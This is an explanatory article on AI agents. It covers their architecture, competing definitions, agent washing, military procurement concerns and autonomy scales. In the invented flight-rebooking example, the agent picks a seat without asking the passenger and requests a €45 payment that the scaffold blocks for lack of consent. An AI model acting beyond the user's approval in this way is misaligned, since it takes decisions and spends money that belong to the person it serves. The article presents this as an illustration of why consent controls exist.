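# AI Agents, from Personal Assistants to Autonomous Weapons

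## What an AI agent is made of

An airline cancels a flight, and an assistant program on the passenger's phone finds and books another seat. A weapon circles over a road, matches a vehicle in its camera image to a class of target, and dives on it, though no person chose that vehicle.

People call the assistant an AI agent, and some call the weapon one too. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, using the result of each action to choose the next. Researchers disagree about which systems count as agents, but they list similar parts, which are easiest to see in the assistant.

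### The model and the scaffold

Most agents now on sale are built around a general-purpose model, a large model trained on broad data that people can use for many tasks. Researchers also call this a foundation model, and examples include the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. By itself, such a model only returns an output for each input. If a user types "rebook my flight", it returns advice on rebooking flights. It cannot open the airline's website, keeps no record of the exchange, and does nothing more until someone sends another input.

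The scaffold is the ordinary software that turns a language model into an agent. A workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as the software through which the model reaches a browser, a code interpreter or other outside tools. The scaffold and the model exchange mostly text. The scaffold sends the model a list of tools, with a name and a description for each. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format (say, a flight search with a date and two airports), the scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the model's next input.

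In a personal assistant, the scaffold handles perception by converting emails, web pages or screenshots into input for the model. It also handles memory. Since the model retains nothing between calls, the scaffold stores the record of the task and sends it again each time, and it may also keep a longer-lived file of the user's preferences. The model plans by breaking the goal into smaller tasks, and the scaffold keeps that plan in the record so that the model can follow or revise it later. A tool is anything the model can call on to learn about or change the world, such as a search engine, a payment service or a drone's flight controller.

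These parts become an agent when they run in a loop. The record, *h*, contains the goal, the instructions and everything that has happened so far. The model takes *h* and returns an action *a*. The scaffold carries out *a*, receives a result *o*, adds *a* and *o* to *h*, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer instead of an action, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on time, cost or number of steps.

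Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, divide an agent into four modules: perception, cognition, action and learning. They mention reinforcement learning, in which rewards and penalties shape behaviour, but most language-model agents undergo that training before release. Changes that occur while a customer uses the agent are usually to its memory rather than to the model.

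### A cancelled flight, step by step

The trace below is an invented example. Its parts follow the generic architecture that *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) drew from the technical and policy literature. In it, a passenger was due to fly from Geneva to Lisbon on Thursday evening.

| Step | What the model receives | What it requests | What the scaffold does | What comes back |
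|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions, the tool list, and the airline's email cancelling the 18:40 flight | The calendar for Thursday and Friday | Queries the calendar app | A meeting in Lisbon at 10:00 on Friday |
| 2 | All of that, plus the meeting | The user's travel preferences | Searches the memory file | Aisle seat; no arrivals after midnight |
| 3 | Plus the preferences | The airline's rebooking page | Opens a browser, fills in the saved password, copies the page's text | Two free options: via Madrid, arriving at 00:40, or direct on Friday at 06:15, arriving at 07:55 |
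| 4 | Plus the two options | A seat on the 06:15 | Clicks the button | An error: the flight is full |
| 5 | Plus the error | A wider search, partner airlines included | Runs the search | A direct flight at 06:50, arriving at 08:30, for €45 extra |
| 6 | Plus the new option | Payment of €45 for the 06:50 | Blocks the payment, because a rule requires the user's consent, and sends the user both remaining options | The user picks the 06:50 |
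| 7 | Plus the user's choice | The same payment, now with consent | Pays and submits the booking | A confirmation code |
| 8 | Plus the code | A new calendar entry | Writes the entry | Success |

After step 8 the scaffold calls the model once more. The model returns a short message for the user and no tool request, so the loop stops.

The model generated the wider search in step 5 from its input, which included the error message and the time of the meeting. No programmer had written a rule for a flight that fills up between the search and the booking. Without such a rule, a fixed script would have stopped at step 4.

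The block in step 6, by contrast, is ordinary code. The model requested the payment and the scaffold blocked it. Commercial products have similar controls. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can pay for purchases, but the user confirms every payment, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). They also sign in to websites with saved passwords that never reach the model, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* describes. Designers choose where to put such a block. In the trace, the agent tried to take the free 06:15 seat without asking, and a passenger who preferred to travel that night might well have objected.

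The trace also shows how an early mistake can spoil the result. If the calendar had returned the wrong week in step 1, the booking could have been useless even if every later step was sensible. If each of the eight steps succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, all eight succeed about 85% of the time. Real steps are not independent, as Richard and colleagues stress, because each output becomes part of the next input and variation builds up along the chain. Agents can also recover from errors, as this one did after step 4. The 85% is therefore only a rough guide, but the calculation shows why a model that looks reliable on single questions may be much less reliable on errands with many steps.

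### The model, the agent and the deployed system

Richard and colleagues distinguish three levels that news accounts of an episode like this tend to lump together as "the AI". The model interprets, reasons and selects actions. The agent is the model plus its scaffold, with memory, tools and the loop. The deployed system is all the agents and people involved, and the organisation around them. These distinctions were made for military command, but they suit the flight just as well. In that case, the deployed system includes the passenger who taps "yes", the airline's website, the company that runs the assistant and the firm that issued the card.

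Faults at the three levels need different fixes. If the model reads 00:40 as an afternoon arrival, a better model may help. If a payment goes through without consent, the fault lies in the scaffold, and improving the model will not reliably fix it. If the passenger approves the €45 without reading the message, the model and the scaffold may both have worked as intended.

Test scores also reflect more than one level. SWE-bench is a test of 2,294 real problems from GitHub, the site where programmers share code. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives two early results. Claude 2, then the best-performing model, solved 1.96% of the problems, while SWE-agent, which gives a model an interface for working on a computer, solved 12.5%. SWE-agent ran on a newer model, so the scaffold alone doesn't explain the gap. But a score like this measures a model and scaffold together, so it may not hold for the same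 model in another product.

In a deployed system, the number of agents per person matters. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed usage data from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, and found that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Several of its authors work for OpenAI. Axios reports in *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally worn out from supervising several fast-moving streams of work. When one person supervises more agents, each agent gets less of that person's attention, even if the model and scaffold stay the same. Richard and colleagues argue more generally that introducing agents changes who decides what and who knows what, and that tests of a single agent will not reveal the effects.

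### From planners to personal agents

Programs that pursue goals are much older than language models. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built a planner called STRIPS around 1970. It represented the world as a list of logical statements and each action by its preconditions and effects. Booking a flight, for example, requires a free seat and results in a ticket. The program then searched for a sequence of actions that led from the present state to the goal. This method depends on someone writing down every relevant fact and action in advance, so it cannot use an airline's email written in ordinary English. Rickli and Knappe count STRIPS and its successor NOAH among the forerunners of today's agents, and note that the four modules resemble those of Soar, an older rule-based architecture for modelling thought.

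In the 1990s, "software agent" became a common term for programs that monitored computer networks or controlled industrial equipment. Many used a design that represented beliefs, goals and intentions explicitly, and programmers still wrote the rules that connected them.

Reinforcement learning replaced many such rules with practice. An agent of this type tries actions, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts so that rewarded actions become more likely. AlphaGo, built by the company DeepMind, learned the board game Go from records of human games and then from millions of games against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo met the definition of an agent because it had a goal, a view of the board, a choice of moves and an opponent's reply to take into account, but it could only play Go.

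Language models were broader than AlphaGo, but at first they only produced text. In *From Language to Action*, Chowa, Alvi and colleagues (2025) point to three systems from around 2023, when the field turned to agents. In ReAct, a model alternated between written reasoning and actions, and received the result of each action as input. Toolformer trained a model to insert calls to tools, such as a calculator, into its own text. In Reflexion, a model wrote notes on its failed attempts and received them as input on the next try. Each system contains part of the loop in the flight trace. Chowa and colleagues also found that single agents of this kind often struggled when a changing environment required them to track context, use outside memory and choose tools at the same time.

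Commercial products followed once model companies had settled on standard formats for tool requests. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs from a command line, and OpenAI released Codex that April. Other agents of that period used a web browser, clicking and typing as a person would. Axios reports that both companies released desktop apps in 2026, which opened the tools to people who do not write code.

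The personal agents of late 2026 combine the same parts with a chat interface. OpenAI presented dots on 29 September. According to The Indian Express, each one has a model (GPT-6 Astra), its own cloud computer, a browser, connections to more than 4,000 apps and a memory that carries over between channels. Users give it tasks by chat or voice call, and access through the workplace messaging apps Slack and Microsoft Teams is planned. When it has no task, it looks through connected apps for useful things to do, and in that mode the scaffold lets it read but not send or change anything.

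### What people use agents for in late 2026

People mostly use AI agents to write software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool requests from customers who build on its models, and software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of them. No other field, including customer service, sales and finance, accounted for more than a few percent. The figure overstates coding somewhat, because Anthropic counted individual requests and a programming task involves many of them. It also covers only one company's customers, up to early 2026. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), which does not rely on a vendor's own logs, also found that coding agents are common. It studied more than 120,000 code repositories and put adoption at 22% to 29% in February 2026.

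Office work is catching up with software development as a use for agents. In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users. About 20% were knowledge workers outside software development, who used it mainly for reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. In July OpenAI added ChatGPT Work, which carries out multi-step office tasks, and soon claimed 10 million weekly users for the two products combined, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). By the end of September the figure was more than 35 million, according to a company announcement relayed in Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). These are OpenAI's own counts, and they don't distinguish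 people who delegated a week's work from people who tried the product once.

There is much less evidence for errands like the flight. Dots reached OpenAI's $20-a-month plan only in December, Mediasat reports, and the payment service is open only to some US subscribers. TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* reports almost no use of agents on those three companies' services. The National Law Review's *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity* mentions surveys suggesting that many people are reluctant to let an agent read their email, move their money or rebook their travel.

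## Which systems count as AI agents

The flight assistant counts as an agent under almost any definition. Other software is harder to classify, and researchers were arguing about it long before today's language models existed. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeated the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI. They thought the disagreement might do no harm as long as people were building useful things, but warned that "agent" could become a "noise" term, open to misuse.

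After thirty years, there is still no agreed definition of an agent. In January 2026, Singapore released a governance framework for agentic AI, meaning AI that has the properties of an agent to a marked degree. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) quotes the framework's statement that there is no consensus on what defines an agent.

### Four definitions, from loose to strict

The loosest definition in wide use comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, they define an agent as anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it. Receiving keystrokes counts as sensing, and displaying text on a screen counts as acting. They accept that even a pocket calculator would qualify, since it could be viewed as choosing to display 4 after receiving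 2 + 2, but add that this view hardly helps anyone understand calculators. They offered the definition as a tool for analysing systems and said explicitly that it does not divide the world into agents and non-agents.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, wanted a definition that separates agents from other programs. They pointed out that if an environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, then every program is an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition. Franklin and Graesser instead define an agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and thereby affects what it will sense later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then waits for someone to start it again. A spell checker run on a finished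 document fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects words as the user types might qualify.

Franklin and Graesser count goals that a designer has built in as part of a system's "own agenda", so this requirement is less demanding than it sounds. They concede that a thermostat and a bacterium meet their definition, and that the resulting class is probably too large to be useful until researchers narrow it with further requirements, such as learning.

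Wooldridge and Jennings listed four properties, which they called a weak notion of agency:

- **Autonomy:** the system works without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- **Social ability:** it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people.
- **Reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time.
- **Pro-activeness:** it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal, as well as responding to events.

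*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defines agentic systems as those that take actions that consistently advance a goal over an extended period, without anyone having specified their behaviour in advance. The last condition, which none of the older definitions contains, excludes an ordinary script, however long it runs.

The order from loose to strict is approximate. Only Wooldridge and Jennings require communication, so a system can fail their test and still pass OpenAI's.

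### The same five systems under each definition

Five examples make the differences easier to see. A thermostat switches a boiler on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. A chatbot with no tools and no memory beyond the conversation only returns text. In a fixed workflow, a script runs every night, sends each new customer email to a language model, gets back one of three labels and moves the email to the matching folder. DeepMind's AlphaGo plays a match of Go. A programmer tells a 2026 coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, to fix a bug. The agent reads the files, changes the code, runs the tests and revises its change if a test fails.

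| System | Russell and Norvig | Franklin and Graesser | Wooldridge and Jennings | Shavit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes: heating the room changes the temperature it senses next | No: it takes no initiative and communicates with nobody | No: its maker fixed its behaviour in advance |
| Chatbot that only answers | Yes: text in, text out | Doubtful: its replies affect what the user types next, but it does nothing until someone writes | No: it responds without taking the initiative | Barely |
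| Fixed workflow | Yes | No: sorting tonight's emails does not change tomorrow's, and it stops after each run | No: it takes no initiative | Barely: the model picks a label, but a programmer fixed the steps |
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes, during a game | Only in part: it does not communicate | Yes, but only for Go |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes, during a task | Yes | Yes, to a high degree |

Most of these verdicts are based on the wording of each definition, but a few come from the researchers themselves. Franklin and Graesser ruled on the thermostat. Shavit and colleagues contrast agentic systems with language models that answer questions, and they count Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov, as an earlier agentic system. AlphaGo is similar to Deep Blue.

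Russell and Norvig's column can't separate agents from other systems, as they would agree. The working definition from the flight example, a system that uses each result to choose its next action, is more useful here. AlphaGo and the coding agent meet it, while the chatbot and the workflow do not. The thermostat meets it only if following one fixed rule counts as choosing. None of the four definitions mentions language models, so a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention can also qualify.

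The workflow is the hardest to classify in practice, because it contains the same kind of model as the coding agent. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) collects several current definitions that classify it differently. Anthropic reserves "agent" for systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools, which excludes the nightly sorter. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, requires only that a language model decide the control flow, meaning which part of the program runs next. The sorter arguably qualifies, because its label selects a folder. It easily fits the description from the news site VentureBeat, which described agents as software that reasons and performs business tasks with generative AI.

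### A threshold or a matter of degree

Bent, who works at Duke University, thinks this looseness has started to damage research. Bent cites two papers from the same AI conference that both use the word "agents" in their titles. One describes several language models connected in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. The other describes agents trained with reinforcement learning for tasks such as hide and seek. A standard test for one kind of system would reveal little about the other.

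Bent proposes three minimum requirements for an AI agent. Its actions must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way. It must pursue goals through multi-step plans and adapt those goals to circumstances. It must also keep an up-to-date record of the state of its environment that persists between interactions. Bent grades only systems that meet all three requirements, assigning one of three levels on each of five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning and autonomy. A personal assistant that keeps a calendar, arranges travel and makes calls gets the lowest level for learning and the intermediate level for the other four.

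Bent says simple chatbots are not agents because they change little in the world and keep no lasting record. The coding agent qualifies, but the thermostat and the nightly sorter do not, since neither makes a plan of several steps. AlphaGo is harder to classify because it plans many moves ahead and keeps track of the board, but its goal never changes, and Bent rules out fixed targets. Yet Bent counts an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, even though its only goal is a clean floor. Bent also excludes expert systems (older programs that apply hand-written rules) partly because they do not learn, although learning is not among the three requirements and, by Bent's own account, the vacuum cleaner does not improve with experience either.

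These inconsistencies look fixable, and the case for some threshold is strong, because anyone who designs a test, writes a regulation or signs a contract about agents has to know which systems it covers. The main drawback is that the answer can depend on small technical details. Bent accepts that, of two systems with similar architectures, one may count as an agent and the other may not because of how their developers implemented them. Bent also accepts that language models with tools, and programs that recommend films or products, could be classified either way. Researchers also still haven't agreed on how to measure the requirements.

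Shavit and colleagues describe systems by their degree of "agenticness" and reject a sharp line between agents and other systems. Agenticness rises with the difficulty and range of the goals a system can achieve, the complexity of its environment, its ability to adapt to the unexpected, and how far it works without human help. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) reserves "agent" for systems with a relatively high degree of agency, and puts image classifiers and text-to-image models at the low end. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) also treats agency as a matter of degree and does not adopt any one of the existing definitions.

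The best argument for this view is that developers change their systems gradually. They add a search tool to a chatbot, then a memory file, then permission to send email. Each addition increases what the system can do and what can go wrong, but no single one turns a non-agent into an agent. If precautions grow with the degree of agency, nobody has to pick one addition as the point where the system became an agent. Franklin and Graesser made a related point in 1996 when they wrote that only mathematical concepts have sharp edges. They still proposed a sharp definition, knowing that it would fail in borderline cases.

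However, a scale does not establish where an obligation begins. An index of agents has to include some products and leave others out, but its criterion, that a system be agentic to a "significant" degree, leaves open what "significant" means. A scale also makes it easier to apply the word too broadly, since a salesperson can describe nearly any program as slightly agentic.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Bent grades every system above the threshold, and people who prefer degrees still need cut-off points when they write a rule. Those cut-offs can differ by purpose. A bank might care whether a system can make payments without consent, while a researcher comparing test results might care more about whether it plans, so one definition is unlikely to suit both.

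Bent anticipated the objection that nobody can impose vocabulary on a field as decentralised as AI, and offered the framework as a tool researchers could adopt if they found it useful. Uptake looks modest so far, since Lassiter and Bent (2026) still begin *Defining AI Agents* by noting that there is no standard definition. They report that this causes problems for ordinary users. Shome and colleagues found that people were unsure what agents could do and when a person had to take over. Some hesitated to type an instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go, a worry the researchers named "prompt gambling". Clearer labels might help, though unfamiliar software can cause the same hesitation even when everyone agrees on the vocabulary.

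### Whether an agent needs beliefs and intentions

Wooldridge and Jennings also described a stronger notion of agency, which was common among AI researchers at the time. On this view, an agent has the four properties of the weak notion and is also a system that people design or describe with concepts they normally apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. People use such concepts when they say, for example, that a passenger who rebooks a flight wants to get to Lisbon and believes that the plane goes there.

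The philosopher Daniel Dennett showed how to use these concepts without looking inside the machine. He used the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour people can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. But almost anything qualifies. The AI researcher Yoav Shoham gave the example of a light switch. We can coherently describe it as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want current, and we tell it what we want by flicking it. This description fits everything the switch does, but it adds nothing because people already understand the mechanism.

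Wooldridge and Jennings therefore tightened the test, defining an agent as a system whose simplest consistent description needs beliefs and desires. This excludes the thermostat, but whether a system counts as an agent now depends partly on how much the observer knows about it. An engineer who understands a device completely may not need to describe it as having beliefs, while a customer might find that the quickest way to predict what it will do. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had argued in the 1970s that such descriptions are most useful for systems whose structure people know only in part.

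Language models fit McCarthy's description well. Nobody can read a plan directly from the billions of numbers inside one, so "it chose the 06:50 because it believed the meeting was at ten" may be the shortest useful explanation of what the flight assistant did. The explanation is convenient, but it doesn't establish that the model has beliefs in the sense the passenger does.

Philosophers disagree about what agency requires. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sets out three views. One holds that beliefs and desires must cause an action. Another allows actions without prior intention, such as catching a falling object by reflex. A third distinguishes agents that can reflect on their own desires, as a person might ask why they eat when they are anxious. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require AI agents to have human-like mental states. They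 note that a robot can cross a room and carry out complex tasks there without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. Shavit and colleagues also separate agenticness from consciousness and self-motivation, and Bent avoids the word "agency" because of its philosophical weight.

Governance definitions leave out intention for practical reasons. An inspector can check whether a system made a payment and whether anyone approved it, but has no accepted test for whether the system intended to pay. If a rule applied only to systems with intentions, a company could escape it by denying that its product had any, and a court would then have to decide a question that philosophers have not settled. A passenger who loses €45 to an unauthorised payment also loses the same amount whether or not the system intended to pay.

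The law uses "agent" in a different sense, for someone who acts on behalf of a principal, as a lawyer does for a client. This sense concerns authority and duty more than mental life. Raji and Bashir found both senses in research on agentic AI, where some writers ask how well a system can pursue a goal and others ask whom it acts for.

### What companies mean by "agent"

Raji and Bashir left weapons out of their review. In narrowing their selection to 21 papers, they removed 552 on physical autonomous devices, including drones and military equipment, because governing these differs from governing software. Yasir Atalan, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, approach the problem from a military perspective. Their brief, *Lost in Definition*, compares how leading companies define agents.

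Of the seven features compared, autonomy was the only one every company required. The definitions differed on the other six: reliance on a language model, learning from feedback, memory, planning, collaboration with people or other systems, and perception of the environment. They differed either in how much weight they gave a feature or in whether they mentioned it at all.

The definitions agree only loosely even on autonomy. IBM and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describe a range from simple agents that follow strict rules to agents that learn. The thermostat would probably fall at the bottom of that range. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, but the consultancy McKinsey counts customer service chatbots as rudimentary AI agents.

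### Agent washing

Such loose usage makes it easy to sell simple software as an agent. Critics call this agent washing, after greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly its products are. Suppose the vendor of the nightly email sorter renames it an "AI email agent" and doubles the price. The software still runs the same steps in the same order. The vendor may not be lying, because the sorter meets both Russell and Norvig's definition and VentureBeat's.

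Buyers can learn more by asking what the product does when a step fails. The flight assistant widened its search when the free seat disappeared, while the sorter would stop or repeat the same step. An error the buyer chooses is a better test than one the vendor has prepared, because a programmer can always script the recovery from a known problem.

CSIS describes the same practice in defence sales, where vendors who call basic automation an "agent" pass off modest tools as transformational. It also describes companies that avoid scrutiny by marketing powerful tool-using systems as simple assistants. This is probably more dangerous than overselling a script, which loses the customer money, because a customer who mistakes an agent for a harmless assistant may give it passwords and permissions that nobody has reviewed.

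### Three views of agency and six questions

Atalan, Reynolds and Jensen trace part of the confusion to three philosophical views of where agency lies, each of which leads officials to test different things.

| View | Where agency lies | Military example | What officials would test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internalist | In the machine, which turns inputs into actions | A surveillance drone that identifies a target and selects a sensor using only its own recognition software | The model: test scores, robustness, technical safeguards |
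| Embodied | In the machine's interaction with its surroundings | An undersea vehicle that has to cope with currents and avoid collisions | The vehicle: field trials, safety certification, limits on where it may operate |
| Relational | In the organisation, as people, procedures and software work together | A planning tool that changes how a military staff develops options and delegates authority | The whole arrangement: training, workflow, who answers for mistakes |

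CSIS prefers the relational view for defence and keeps the other two for narrower jobs such as certifying a vehicle. Its main example is a system that proposes courses of action to a commander. The proposals depend on the model, the databases engineers let it use, how the screen presents the options, and how far training has taught officers to trust them. Testing the model alone would not show whether junior officers still feel able to question its advice. The argument is persuasive for planning tools, but less so for a vehicle out of contact with its operators, where the physical tests of the embodied view matter more.

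To put the relational view into practice, CSIS would have defence agencies classify each system with six questions:

1. Where does it sit in the workflow? It might generate options, route information or carry out decisions.
2. What can it start by itself, and what needs a person's approval?
3. Does it work in a team with people, with other agents, or both?
4. Who is responsible when it acts: the developer, the operator, the commander or the institution?
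5. How do earlier choices about its design and the surrounding workflow shape its outputs now?
6. Which human routines does it disrupt, and how?

The first two questions are enough to distinguish between systems that are all called "agents". The flight assistant finds options and makes the booking. It can select a free seat by itself but needs consent to pay. A travel chatbot finds options but cannot start any action. A buyer can record these differences without deciding which of the two is an agent.

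The questions would suit almost any software an organisation uses, so someone still has to set a threshold for which programs must be assessed against them. CSIS proposes including all new defence programs that involve planning, acting or using tools. It would also tag any system that is labelled agentic or has agent-like features, though officials would have to judge what counts as agent-like.

### The expected harm to military procurement

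CSIS expects the confusion to cause harm in testing, purchasing and safety and legal review. No standard set of tests can suit both a simple script and an autonomous decision-support system, but vendors may call either one an agent. If a defence ministry asks for "agentic capabilities" without saying what the system must do, very different products can meet the requirement. The ministry may receive what CSIS calls a glorified chatbot, or a system with more autonomy than it realised. Evaluators may not know which legal reviews and safety checks apply. In the worst case CSIS imagines, one vague word covers both a helpful chatbot and a combat-ready swarm, and the United States, without understanding the risks, accidentally deploys a system that can start an operation.

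The brief gives no example of a purchase that has gone wrong in this way. Its evidence is that companies define agents differently, and from this it predicts harm to procurement. The prediction is plausible, since vendors can profit from overstating what a product can do and can avoid scrutiny by understating it, but the brief does not show how often either happens in defence contracts.

CSIS wants vendors to supply a sheet that maps each product's capabilities onto agreed categories, and wants testing to match those categories. An agent with high autonomy and access to critical systems would be tested with realistic scenarios, simulated attacks and exercises involving the staff who will use it. An advisory tool could need less testing. Because the vendor fills in the sheet, the buyer would still have to check it against what the system does.

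## Degrees of autonomy and other ways agents differ

AI agents differ in how much they do alone, what they can affect and how many kinds of work they can handle, so readers can infer little about these properties from a product being called an agent. The properties also vary separately. AlphaGo, for example, chose every move of a match without help, but it could only play Go. Chatbots can discuss almost any subject but do nothing until someone writes to them.

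### Four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control, and efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and change it. Goal complexity is how difficult the agent's goals are, and generality is the range of tasks and settings in which the agent works well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the autonomy grades from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars. The principal in the table is whoever the agent acts for.

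| Grade | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any field |
| 1 | Does one task alone; the principal directly oversees the rest | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does several tasks alone; the principal must be ready to take over at any time | One goal that takes a more complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
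| 3 | Does most tasks alone; the principal contributes to critical decisions | Several subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several fields that need different skills, such as language and logic |
| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the rest | Many subgoals to balance and put in order, some of them hard in themselves | Most fields of human mental work |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight or control | Sets its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human mental work |

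Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a complex goal to a large maze with many choices at each junction. Switching off a light takes one step, while setting a country's interest rate involves several conflicting aims. Conditions also make a goal harder, as when a search drone must cover the most ground while saving energy and avoiding hazards. They suggest a rough measure of complexity based on the length of the plan a task requires, judged against the effort people typically need for it.

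Efficacy has a separate table because it combines how much an agent can change with where it acts. A simulated environment is closed and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, the agent acts on objects directly, and the result may be irreversible.

| Environment | Can only observe | Minor impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
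|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Much of what software agents now do falls between the mediated and the physical environment. An agent that deletes a company's customer database moves no physical object, but no person has to act on its command for the loss to occur. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix a starting point and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

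They used the four scales to draw profiles of four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo scores E.1 because its moves could affect nothing outside the game. Waymo's car scores A.4 because it drives without a person at the wheel but may ask for remote help in unusual situations. Newer models have long since replaced both language models, so those two rows describe products of 2022 and 2024. An agent's profile can also change while its model stays the same, since new tools or a new setting may give it more power.

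Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme only partly overlaps with Bent's five dimensions, which Lassiter and Bent also use to organise their survey. It has no separate scales for learning or coherence over time, which Bent includes, but it does have one for generality, which Bent doesn't treat as a separate dimension.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, look only at autonomy, which they define as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The user can be a person or another AI agent. To illustrate the levels, they imagine one agent with a fixed model, tools and computer. They give it the same request each time, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and change only the user's role.

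1. **Operator:** the user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
2. **Collaborator:** the user edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the work (the data analysis, say) and can take over any of the agent's tasks.
3. **Consultant:** the agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's views. The user can pause it and request changes, but cannot take over.
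4. **Approver:** the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a step that requires consent.
5. **Observer:** the agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has and need not increase it as the agent becomes more capable. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses their levels of autonomy to grade the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the levels for regulated work, where it describes low autonomy as often intentional.

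An agent's level of autonomy is harder to measure than to describe. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on test tasks without any help and classing it as level 5 if it reaches a set success rate. If it falls short, the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. But an agent can fail the unaided round either because its developer made it wait for consent or because it isn't good enough to finish alone. The tester would have to read the logs to find out which.

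### High capability with low autonomy, and the reverse

Two systems at the oil company ExxonMobil show how a developer can restrict a capable agent. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the company, rate what a system can do and what it is allowed to do on separate five-level scales.

Asked to "find and fix data gaps", one system for drilling-sensor data can locate a gap, work out the cause from the logs and start a repair job. The researchers rate its capability at level 4, meaning it can pursue an open-ended goal without step-by-step supervision. The company limits it to level 3, where a person approves consequential actions, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data.

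The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision (level 3), but it may only give advice (level 2). Nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well, and interpreting the reports often takes an engineer's judgement. This is the company's account of its own systems, but it shows that separating what a system can do from what it may do works as a practical rule, and that the company limited this system because of the consequences of a mistake.

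Feng and colleagues illustrate the reverse case with an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It does large numbers of sums in the background of a program without supervision, so it has high autonomy though it can do very little. It has no obvious place in Zheng and colleagues' scheme, because there capability sets the upper limit on permission and a calculator would probably be classed at the lowest level.

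### Three axes for unmanned vehicles

Robotics engineers faced this problem much earlier. From 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held workshops at which military and civilian users of unmanned vehicles tried to agree on how to describe autonomy. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) published the results in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*. They point out that a washing machine needs no help during a wash, but is not highly autonomous in any useful sense.

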